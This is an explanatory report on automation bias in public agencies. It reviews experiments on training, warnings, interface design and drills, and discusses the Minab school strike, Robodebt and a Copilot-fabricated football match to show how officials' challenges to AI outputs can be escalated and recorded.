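Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI system or a person. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore turn people who distrust AI into people who trust it too readily. But Horowitz and Kahn did not train anyone, and people who know a lot about AI probably differ from others in many ways.

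In 2025 Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the course covered what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. About 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

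Physicians offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, and those offered some faulty ones scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 8 to 20. The first group's preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases and the second group's in 76.1 per cent. If the second group matched the first on the three cases where its advice was sound, it was right in about 62 per cent of the cases where the advice was faulty. Many of these physicians therefore reached the right diagnosis despite the faulty advice, though some may never have opened it.

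The comparison group had correct answers available for the same cases, so part of the 14-point gap may reflect the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. A third group working without ChatGPT would have shown how much. The researchers randomised the errors but not the training. The trial therefore shows that physicians can still be misled after taking this course, but not whether they would have done even worse without it.

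Other medical trials also lack an untrained comparison group. For example, all 60 physicians in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* had AI training. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites recent work suggesting that LLMs help physicians more when the physicians also receive AI-literacy training. But comparing separate trials cannot isolate the effect of training, because the physicians, cases and models also differ.

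Even less is known about courses for civil servants. Governments tend to publish how many officials enrolled or finished, and sometimes whether they liked the course. None appears to have published a comparison of how many wrong outputs officials caught with and without the training. An agency can use attendance figures to show that it offered training, but not that its officials now make better challenges.

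### Warnings about automation bias

Warnings can change what people believe about a system without changing what they do. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students monitored a simulated flight, half of them with an automated aid. The researchers told that half that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments were always accurate. Those students thought the aid's instructions were right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94. Yet on average they followed 3.9 of its six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none of them.

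So these students followed wrong instructions even though they underestimated the aid. They knew that it made mistakes, but they still had to check the instruments each time to find out whether the instruction was wrong. The aid still improved their overall performance. They responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it.

More specific training can help. In a later experiment, published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that training focused on automation bias and the errors it causes reduced commission errors, but not omission errors. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is consistent with the experiment if "prevent" means eliminate, but it would be too pessimistic if it meant that training never reduces the bias.

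### Practice on cases where the system fails

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), compared a warning alone with a warning plus experience of an aid's failures. Twenty-four engineering students, one of whom the researchers later excluded, supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. The aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that it could fail. During training, half of them also saw it miss two of ten faults, and the experimenter made sure afterwards that they knew about both.

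The students then worked through 14 faults. The aid dealt correctly with the first nine, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a false diagnosis for the last one:

| | Only warned | Warned and saw missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| **Failed to notice the first missed fault** | 80% | 18% |
| **Failed to notice the second missed fault** | 22% | 18% |
| **Followed the false diagnosis** | About 74% | About 74% |

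The first row shows a large difference, even with only about ten people in each group. The difference had almost disappeared by the second missed fault, apparently because the warned group had learned the same lesson from the first. Practice lets an agency's officials learn from a missed alarm that harms nobody.

The last row shows that the training had a narrow effect. Students who had seen the aid miss faults looked at the instruments more often when no alarm was sounding, but they checked its diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others did. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by the same group that found the reverse: people who had seen false diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more carefully but did not watch more closely when the aid was silent. A benefits official who has practised on false fraud alerts may therefore be no better at noticing a fraud that the model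 missed, so officials need to practise on each kind of failure.

The students who caught the false diagnosis had previously looked at 89 per cent of the readings needed to verify the aid's diagnoses, compared with 49 per cent for those who followed it. But checking thoroughly wasn't always enough, since a fifth of those who followed the false diagnosis had looked at every reading that could have proved it wrong. The students needed practice in interpreting the evidence as well as in finding it.

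### Accountability and a second reviewer

Holding people accountable for their decisions can help, depending on what they are accountable for. Jovchevski and colleagues report that in Skitka's experiments, participants accountable for their overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors. Those accountable only for a separate task, keeping a symbol on a moving target, did not benefit. By analogy, an agency that judges officials by how many cases they close gives them little reason to check AI recommendations.

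The result was weaker with professional pilots. *Automation Bias*, a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that holding pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Professional pilots are already responsible for the aircraft, so an experimenter's demand may add little. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation double-checked more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

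Adding a second reviewer does not necessarily help people catch an automated aid's mistakes. In their experiment on training and automation bias, Skitka and her colleagues also compared two-person crews with people working alone, and prompted some participants to verify the aid's instructions. The crews missed just as many problems that the aid had failed to flag, and followed just as many of its wrong instructions. Each member may have assumed the other was checking, or both may have relied on the aid.

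The crew members in these experiments worked together with the same aid, so other forms of double review might still help. An agency could have the second reviewer work from the evidence alone, as the hydrologist did in the flood example. That would take roughly twice the staff time, and these experiments did not test it.

### Deciding before seeing the output

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among users as highly trained as pilots. An interface could instead hide the AI's output until the official has recorded a judgement. The official would then have to look at the evidence first, and any conflict with the output would be obvious.

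Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three interface designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants chose ingredient substitutions to make meals lower in carbohydrates, with recommendations from a simulated AI system. Some saw the recommendation and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait for the recommendation, or click to see it. Taken together, these three designs made people less likely to follow wrong recommendations than explanations alone did, but people still followed some. The designs most helped people who enjoy thinking hard, so an agency might see less benefit among the officials who most need help.

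People can also abandon an initial judgement easily. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) asked 81 members of the public to choose between three diagnoses for a described set of symptoms. Participants then heard a scripted AI recommendation. When it contradicted their choice, they changed their minds 46 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent when it agreed. The researchers did not score any diagnosis as correct, so some of those changes may have been sensible. Because no group heard the recommendation first, the experiment cannot show whether deciding first made people more independent.

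The opposite danger is that people become attached to what they have written down. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite research in which committing firmly to a belief made people more inclined to favour evidence for it. They also cite a study in which mental-health professionals and students trusted an AI recommendation more if it matched the preliminary diagnosis they had made. An official who has recorded the wrong answer could therefore reject a correct output, or become more confident when the system makes the same mistake. Asking officials for a provisional judgement, and for the evidence that would change it, might reduce this danger.

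### Explanations and displayed uncertainty

An explanation helps people challenge an output if it makes the output easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 731 participants (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2023). In their main task, people had to find the exit from a maze, and an AI system suggested an answer. When the maze was hard, explanations that were easy to check against the maze reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions. Explanations made little difference when the maze was easy enough to solve unaided or when the explanation itself was hard to check. The researchers concluded that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. They also found that a larger reward for accuracy reduced overreliance.

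Many real explanations are closer to the hard case. Romeo and Conti found in their review that explanations often made a system more acceptable to users without making their decisions more accurate. Explanations that were too technical or too simple could increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. In the report about the Chinese ship, a fluent paragraph on why the cargo looked suspicious would probably have made the claim more acceptable to readers without helping them judge it. A link to the relevant line of the manifest would have let them check the claim in seconds.

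A system can also display how uncertain it is. After their first trial, Qazi and colleagues tested such a display with 72 physicians trained in AI in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). All the physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, with deliberate errors in three. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was an average from three LLMs of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

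This is promising because the score covered all six cases, so the gain would have been smaller if the cues had led physicians to reject a lot of sound advice. But the trial tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it cannot show which one helped. The errors were also unusually favourable to the traffic light, because people had planted them and the three rating models had no particular reason to share them. LLMs' own mistakes tend to coincide, so a traffic light based on other models may be green when all of them are wrong.

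### Reflection machines and defeaters

Jovchevski and colleagues propose two designs that deliberately interrupt the official. Their paper makes a conceptual case and does not report a trial of either design.

A *reflection machine* asks decision-makers questions before they act on an AI system's output. It might ask a doctor why the system reached its diagnosis, what else could explain the symptoms, or whether anything about the patient is unusual. A *defeater* is a signal that gives a reason to doubt the output. An *undercutting* defeater gives a reason to doubt the data or process behind the output, while a *rebutting* defeater is evidence for a different answer.

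In the flood example, a reflection machine might prompt the officer to consider what she would expect to see at the bridge if the forecast were right. An undercutting defeater could be a note that one rainfall station's figure is ten times higher than its neighbours'. A rebutting defeater could be the upstream gauge reading, which shows a falling river. If the gauge is working, both defeaters would help her reject the false forecast. If its display has been stuck since the morning, the rebutting defeater would encourage her to reject a true warning. A defeater therefore needs to include the source of its data and the time of the reading.

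Jovchevski and colleagues consider whether people might defer to the reflection machine instead. They think the risk is lower because it asks questions rather than asserting facts. That reply works for open questions, but one of their examples is a machine that highlights inconsistencies in the data, which it could get wrong. They also acknowledge that neither design suits decisions that people must make within seconds, and that officials may learn to click through the questions. They suggest varying the follow-up questions according to the official's answers. Officials who see too many defeaters could become overloaded or ignore them all, and they leave the right number for further research.

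### What these measures cost

Extra checking takes time on every case, including the many in which the output is right. In an invented example, an agency receives 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and its officials catch ten of the errors. When they have to record their own judgement before seeing each output, which takes two minutes, they catch 14. The agency has spent about 33 hours catching four more errors, or more than eight hours on each. That time would be well spent if each error might put a child in danger, but probably not if each one sends a reminder to the wrong address. Limiting the requirement to high-stakes decisions would reduce the time it takes.

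Users may also dislike the measures that work. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. An agency that chooses software by staff preference could end up with the version that makes errors hardest to notice. Officials who resent a required step may also type anything to get past it.

It also matters whether accepting or challenging a suggestion takes more effort. *Bias in the Loop*, a 2026 study of how people evaluate AI suggestions, required some participants who flagged an error to type the correct value. These participants made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions than the others. The written answers in the broken-leg rule could have the same effect, because an official can avoid writing them by following the model. An agency could reduce this problem by letting officials flag a doubtful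 output with one click and asking for the written reasons only if they want to override it.

Few experiments measure whether training makes people reject more correct advice. Bahner and colleagues counted missed faults and cases where people followed false diagnoses, but not cases where they rejected correct ones. In *Bias in the Loop*, participants who were sceptical of AI detected errors more reliably and were more accurate overall. The same scepticism could reduce accuracy if nearly all the suggestions were correct.

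### A drill with planted errors

An agency can measure both kinds of mistake in a drill. Suppose it gives an official 40 outputs with their case files, and has planted errors in ten of them. The official challenges seven of the ten wrong outputs and six of the 30 sound ones. This gives three figures:

- The *detection rate* is 7 out of 10, or 70 per cent.
- The *false challenge rate* is 6 out of 30, or 20 per cent.
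- The *share of challenges that were justified* is 7 out of 13, or 54 per cent.

Any one of these figures can look good when the official is doing badly:

| | Wrong outputs challenged | Sound outputs challenged | Detection | False challenges | Justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The official in the drill** | 7 of 10 | 6 of 30 | 70% | 20% | 54% |
| **Someone who challenges everything** | 10 of 10 | 30 of 30 | 100% | 100% | 25% |
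| **Someone who challenges only the most obvious error** | 1 of 10 | 0 of 30 | 10% | 0% | 100% |

The detection rate measures how much protection the official provides. The false challenge rate measures how often the official challenges sound outputs. These challenges mainly cause delay if the official then tests the output, but do more harm if the official rejects it. A manager or specialist can use the share of justified challenges to judge how likely a challenge from this official is to be worth investigating.

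The figures also help to show whether training has improved an official's judgement. Suppose that after a course the same official challenges nine of the ten wrong outputs and 15 of the 30 sound ones. Detection has risen to 90 per cent, but false challenges have risen to 50 per cent. Psychologists combine the two rates into a measure called *d′* ("d-prime"), which indicates how well someone distinguishes the two kinds of output:

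d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false challenge rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 90 per cent becomes 1.28. The official's d′ was 1.37 before the course and 1.28 after it. Under the usual assumptions for d′, the official became more suspicious but no better at telling wrong outputs from right ones. The change could still be worthwhile if missing an error does far more harm than making a needless challenge.

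A single drill gives only a rough estimate of one person's detection rate. An official who catches seven errors out of ten could have a true rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. An agency would need to combine results from many officials, or repeat the drill with new cases, before deciding whether a course had worked.

A quarter of the outputs in the drill are wrong, which may be far more than officials see in their normal work. If 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and an official challenges wrong and sound outputs at the same rates as in the drill, they will challenge 14 wrong outputs and 196 sound ones. Only 7 per cent of their challenges will be justified, compared with 54 per cent in the drill.

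Few people would keep challenging outputs at that rate when 14 out of 15 challenges were unjustified. Suppose that after a few months the official challenges only 3 per cent of sound outputs and 40 per cent of wrong ones. They now catch eight errors instead of 14, yet they seem more discerning because about 22 per cent of their challenges are now justified. In the drill, the official had good reason to look for errors because they knew that someone had planted them.

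People do not always become vigilant when a system is often wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46 per cent when it was wrong. An agency could make a drill more realistic by starting with a similar run of correct outputs. The drill should also include cases where the system fails to raise an alarm, since practice on one kind of failure may not help with another, and use real past mistakes, because invented ones may be easier to spot.

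To measure vigilance when errors are rare, the agency could plant a few errors in ordinary work. Airport security services already do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If one output in 100 contained a planted error, an official who handled 50 outputs a day would see ten in about four weeks. The agency would have to tell staff beforehand that such tests take place, and reveal each planted error before anyone acted on it.

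## Escalating and recording a challenge

An official who spots a planted error in a drill only has to flag it. In real work, the warning also has to reach someone who can still change the decision.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. US intelligence listed the site as a naval facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The school had once been part of a military compound, but satellite images from 2016 showed that it was fenced off from the compound and had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

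Counts of the dead vary. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers. Drop Site News counted at least 156 people, 120 of them children (WBOI, *New report details airstrike on Iranian school*, 2026). A U.S. Senate (2026) letter of 13 July cited reports of at least 175 people, about 120 of them children.

An intelligence analyst had noticed years earlier that the site had changed. The analyst entered remarks about it in a digital tool in 2019, according to *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, a Bloomberg story that the Los Angeles Times carried in June. The tool was not linked to the official database the US uses to develop targets, and nobody passed the remarks to commanders. Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years without updating the database.

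Commanders did receive a more general warning. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays CNN's report that the Pentagon's targeting platform carried alerts telling users to re-verify old intelligence. Much of the data behind the first targets was more than ten years old, and analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites first. Commanders set the alerts aside because they wanted to move quickly.

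In September, Bloomberg reported the findings of a Pentagon inquiry. According to the Hindustan Times, officials said that some staff at US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the operation, had relied too heavily on AI. These staff expected the Maven Smart System, software that brings together intelligence for military planners, to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If both accounts are accurate, the staff relied on Maven for a check that Palantir had never agreed to provide, so the lack of a warning was no reason to think the data were current.

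Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported in March that analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school, or had failed to add that information to the database. He thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search could have found the school. His account is compatible with Bloomberg's later one, because some people left a wrong label in the database and others then trusted software to find such labels. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack the school.

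Most of this rests on unnamed sources, and the June and September accounts both come from Bloomberg, so neither independently confirms the other. NPR has confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon investigation found the US responsible. A UN-backed mission also found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The full Pentagon report was still unpublished in mid-October, when The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* said officials intended to withhold it until after the US midterm elections at the earliest.

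### Robodebt and the invented football match

A challenge can also succeed in one case without changing how others are handled. Australians could appeal to a tribunal against the welfare debts that the Robodebt scheme calculated from their averaged income. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professer who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt, and he made several similar rulings that year. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that the government neither appealed against these rulings nor stopped using the method. The tribunal published decisions only at its second level, where an appeal would have gone, so other claimants could not easily rely on Carney's rulings.

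The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, 32 months after Carney's first ruling, after the Solicitor-General had advised that the practice was unlawful. Carney's rulings helped the people whose cases he heard, but he had objected to the formula itself, and nobody in charge of it had to respond. The commission recommended a system for bringing important tribunal decisions to the attention of senior government lawyers.

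West Midlands Police could not answer a challenge correctly because senior officers did not know the source of one of the force's claims. In 2025 the force supported a ban on fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv attending a match against Aston Villa in Birmingham. Its intelligence report mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never happened. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that the force did not use AI and blamed an internet search. In a letter to Parliament's Home Affairs Committee dated 12 January 2026, he admitted that the false claim had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

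With a note beside the claim saying "from Copilot, not checked against a fixture list", the force could have answered the MPs' question in minutes. The note might also have prompted a colleague to look up the match before the report went out. However, recording the source of each claim would not have prevented the confirmation bias that the police inspectorate identified. The inspectorate found other inaccuracies in the force's case for the ban and concluded that the force had looked for evidence to support a decision it already favoured.

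### When to escalate, and to whom

An official should escalate a disputed output if quick tests have not settled the matter and at least one of these conditions applies:

- Following the output, or rejecting it, could do harm that nobody can undo.
- The official cannot find out where the claim came from or how old the data are.
- The same fault could affect other cases.
- The official lacks the expertise, access or authority to settle the question.

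An official can challenge an output without showing that it is wrong. An analyst who sees a new wall in a satellite image may not know what is behind it, but the wall is reason enough for someone to find out.

Each escalation needs two decisions. A senior caseworker might decide whether to stop a claimant's benefit, but the manager responsible for the model (the system owner) must decide whether the agency should keep using it for similar claimants. In Robodebt, the tribunal could make the first kind of decision but not the second. To avoid this gap, a reviewer who upholds a challenge should send it to the system owner, who must reply in writing. The owner can correct the fault, restrict or suspend the model's use, or explain why the fault affects only that case.

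The deadline for answering a challenge should depend on when the harm would occur. If a benefit is due to stop on Friday, the caseworker needs a decision by Thursday. A duty manager may have only minutes to decide on an evacuation. If a model that handles 2,000 claims a month may be faulty, its owner should reply within days, because each week's delay adds about 460 decisions that may be wrong.

The time limit should start when the official raises the challenge. A bill in the US House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to submit the Minab report within 30 days of completing it. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported in May that the investigation was "coming to an end". Officials later told Bloomberg that it had been almost complete for months, yet the Pentagon still described it as ongoing, so the 30 days might not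 start for a long time.

If a deadline passes without an answer, the dispute should go automatically to the next manager up. The analyst's remarks about the school went unanswered for about seven years. In a letter of 24 July, Senator Tim Kaine asked the Pentagon what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about targets, and what happens after they do. He set a deadline of 14 August (Kaine 2026), but no answer appears to be public.

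### What to do while the dispute is open

Someone also has to decide what to do until the reviewer reaches a conclusion. The safer interim action is usually the one the agency can most easily reverse. A later correction can repair some of the harm done in the meantime, so the agency should compare the harm that would remain after each option.

Suppose a model recommends stopping a woman's housing benefit, and a review will take three weeks. If the model is wrong and the agency stops the payments, it can pay her the arrears later, but she may already have borrowed at high interest or lost her flat. The agency puts this lasting harm at £2,700 on average. If the model is right and the agency keeps paying, it overpays her £900 and expects to recover £600, so the lasting loss is £300. By the threshold formula used earlier, the agency should stop the payments during the review only if the model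 is at least 90 per cent likely to be right:

2,700 / (2,700 + 300) = 0.9

If the register is out of date and the model has only a 68 per cent chance of being right, the agency should keep paying. It also needs to set an end date for the interim arrangement, because the loss from overpaying is small over three weeks but not over three years.

In other cases the reversible choice is to follow the AI's recommendation. If a model flags a batch of medicine as contaminated and a pharmacist doubts it, the hospital can set the batch aside for testing, as long as it has other stock, and return it to the shelf if it is safe. If the hospital uses the batch and the model was right, it cannot take back the doses that patients have already received.

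The building in Minab was not going to move, and a missile strike cannot be undone. Waiting could still have weakened the attack, because people at the neighbouring base might have left once the war began. But the US struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, so commanders could probably have removed one doubtful building from the list without giving up the whole operation. Waiting was also the better choice legally, because attacking forces must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

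### Independent reviewers and protected challengers

Someone who did not build, buy or approve the system, or make the disputed decision, should review the challenge. The findings also need to go to someone who has no reason to suppress them. Centcom's commander ordered the inquiry into the command's Minab strike and sensibly chose an Air Force general from outside Centcom to lead it. But the general submitted the report to Centcom in April, and Centcom still held it in July.

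An inquiry into who was at fault can also prevent people from learning what went wrong. Cohen's sources in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* said that only a handful of officers could see what the investigators had learned from interviews, although commanders still launching strikes could have used it. They also said that nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that review. Even so, an agency can tell its staff within days that some records are ten years out of date while it is still investigating who approved them.

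People who raise unwelcome evidence may worry about their jobs. In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency assessed that American strikes had not "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, contradicting President Trump. According to Cohen, this angered the White House, and the agency's director later lost his post. In Australia, the government did not renew Carney's tribunal appointment when it expired in September 2017. Nobody has shown that his rulings were the reason, but a junior official who knew the story might still keep quiet.

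To reduce this fear, an agency can forbid managers to penalise anyone for a good-faith challenge, even if the output turns out to be right. It can also provide a second route for challenges that bypasses the official's own manager, who may have approved the output. The reviewer should tell the challenger the result and the reasons for it, as a courtesy and because the challenger may notice that the reviewer has misunderstood the evidence.

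Officials who have already acted on a wrong AI output may need a reason to report their mistake. American aviation offers a model. Pilots and other staff can send confidential reports of safety problems to NASA, which does not regulate them, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days.

### What to put in a challenge record

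A challenge record should let someone who was not involved understand the dispute and find out later who was right. Here is an invented example from a housing benefit office:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| **Output and version** | Household model 3.2, 4 May 2026, 9.12 am: "86% likely to live with a partner. Stop benefit from 15 May." |
| **Inputs** | Ex-partner's address from the register, last updated on 2 October 2025. Joint bank account data from January 2026. |
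| **Contrary evidence** | The claimant says he moved out in March. A landlord's letter dated 20 March names her as the only tenant. |
| **Tests** | The caseworker phoned the landlord on the number already in the agency's files, and he confirmed the letter. With the ex-partner's new address, the model's estimate falls to 11%. |
| **Decision** | Override, made by the senior caseworker on 6 May. Payments continue. |
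| **Reasons** | Both inputs date from before the separation. The landlord's evidence does not depend on the register. |
| **People told** | The claimant, the register team and the model's owner, who must reply by 20 May. |
| **Later outcome** | A home visit on 9 June confirmed that she lives alone. The owner checked 37 other recommendations based on old addresses and found that 14 were wrong. |

The caseworker should save the output exactly as it appeared. For a chatbot, the record should also include the full prompt, because the chatbot may give a different answer the next day and a supplier can change a model without telling its users. The tests field should include tests that supported the output, or later readers will get a one-sided account.

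Staff often leave the last field blank because the outcome appears after they have moved on to other cases, so someone should set a diary reminder to fill it in. In the example, the model's owner used the dispute to find 14 other errors, which would probably have gone unnoticed if the caseworker had just corrected the one claim.

The record also has to be visible to the next person who uses the disputed information. The analyst in the Minab case left a written note. According to the Los Angeles Times, at least two systems that analysts use to comment on images have historically not been linked to the official targeting database. A mark on the target's entry in that database, such as "use disputed since 2019, not resolved", would have been much harder to miss. Anyone who overrode the mark should have had to give their name and a reason.

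### Asking for reasons when officials agree

Many systems let officials accept a recommendation with one click but require a form to override it. In *Bias in the Loop*, extra typing seemed to discourage corrections. An official with 40 cases to finish may accept a slightly doubtful output to save ten minutes. The form also gives managers something to criticise if the override turns out badly, whereas an official who wrongly accepts the output can say that the system recommended it.

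An agency can make the effort of accepting and overriding an output more equal without adding to the total time. If officials handle 1,000 outputs and override 50, a ten-minute form for each override takes 500 minutes in total. In the same time, they could write a 30-second note on each of the 1,000 decisions, answering the question "What did you check that did not come from the system?"

Some officials will learn to type "file checked" every time. A manager can discourage this by picking a few decisions at random, including some where the official accepted the recommendation and some where they overrode it, and asking the official to show what they checked. Serious decisions still need longer reasons, but these should be required whether the official accepts or overrides the recommendation. An official who stops a family's only income because a model recommended it should have to explain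 the decision as fully as one who refuses to stop it.

### How to read override rates

An override rate is the share of outputs that officials reject. The rate alone does not show whether they reject the right ones. In this invented example, two offices each receive 1,000 yes-or-no outputs, 100 of them wrong, and both override 10 per cent:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong outputs overridden** | 70 | 15 |
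| **Right outputs overridden** | 30 | 85 |
| **Wrong outputs followed** | 30 | 85 |
| **Final mistakes** | 60 | 170 |

Each office would have made 100 mistakes if it had followed every output. Office A's overrides therefore prevented 40 mistakes, and Office B's added 70. A manager who saw only the override rates would think the offices were performing equally well.

A change in the override rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose Office A's rate falls from 10 to 2 per cent. The developers may have improved the model, or the officials may have stopped checking. To find out, the agency can check whether a random sample of the outputs that officials followed were correct. Before the fall, 30 of the 900 outputs they followed were wrong, or 3.3 per cent. If the model is as inaccurate as before and officials now catch only 16 of its 100 errors, 84 of the 980 outputs they follow will be wrong, or 8.6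 per cent. If the model now makes only 30 errors and officials catch 16 of them, the figure will be 1.4 per cent.

Outcomes can also mislead, because the decision may change them. If a model flags a child as in danger, a social worker intervenes and no harm follows, the warning may look false even though it was right. The agency should therefore record what it did after each output, and sometimes ask specialists to judge the output from the evidence available at the time. It should also consider how serious each mistake was, since one override that prevents an eviction may matter more than ten that correct misspelt names.

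### Logs and incident reports under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires some of these records for high-risk systems. Four of its articles matter most here:

| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| **12** | Providers must design systems to record events automatically in logs. | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| **19** | Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. | The same dates |
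| **26** | Deployers must monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and report risks and serious incidents. | The same dates |
| **73** | Providers must report serious incidents to the national supervisory authority. | Formally 2 August 2026 |

The Digital Omnibus postponed the first three articles, and the August 2028 date is for regulated products and their safety components. Article 73 is in a different part of the act, but it applies only to high-risk systems. The rules that define those systems were also postponed, so Article 73 will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

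Article 26 comes closest to an escalation procedure. If a deployer has reason to think using a system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authority without undue delay. If it identifies a serious incident, it must tell the provider immediately, then the authority. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

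Under Article 73, the provider normally has up to 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate. Before informing the authorities, it must not change the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes.

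These duties cover only part of what a challenge record contains. A log might show that version 3.2 produced a score at 9.12 am, but Article 12 does not require it to include the official's contrary evidence or reasons. Keeping logs for six months may also be too short, because a claimant might win an appeal a year after the decision, when the agency could already have lawfully deleted the log. The incident rules also focus on harm that the system causes. If an official rejects a correct warning and someone dies, the system has not malfunctioned, so the provider may not have to report the death.

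### Whether records lead to changes

There is little evidence that challenge records improve AI systems. No agency appears to have published a comparison of error rates before and after introducing such records, or between offices with and without them. An agency could compare offices by introducing the records in half of them first. It could also publish how many upheld challenges led to a change in the system and how long each change took.

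There is some evidence of changes in the Minab case, but they came after the strike. According to a Bloomberg source, Palantir has since built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. The Pentagon has revised its targeting doctrine, including the section on preventing harm to civilians, though it has not said whether Minab was the reason. It has also introduced an AI project for checking targets. None of this shows that the analyst's remarks would have led to a change if the missiles had hit something else.

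Official criticism had not been enough to get the targeting database replaced either. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described it as "unable to meet current needs". The replacement is years behind schedule, and the doctrine still treats the old database as authoritative.

The military has corrected such records on a large scale before. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, intelligence staff began updating several thousand outdated targets there, using new satellite images and other sources. The work took more than a year, far more time than anyone had for correcting the Iranian list once the order to attack arrived.
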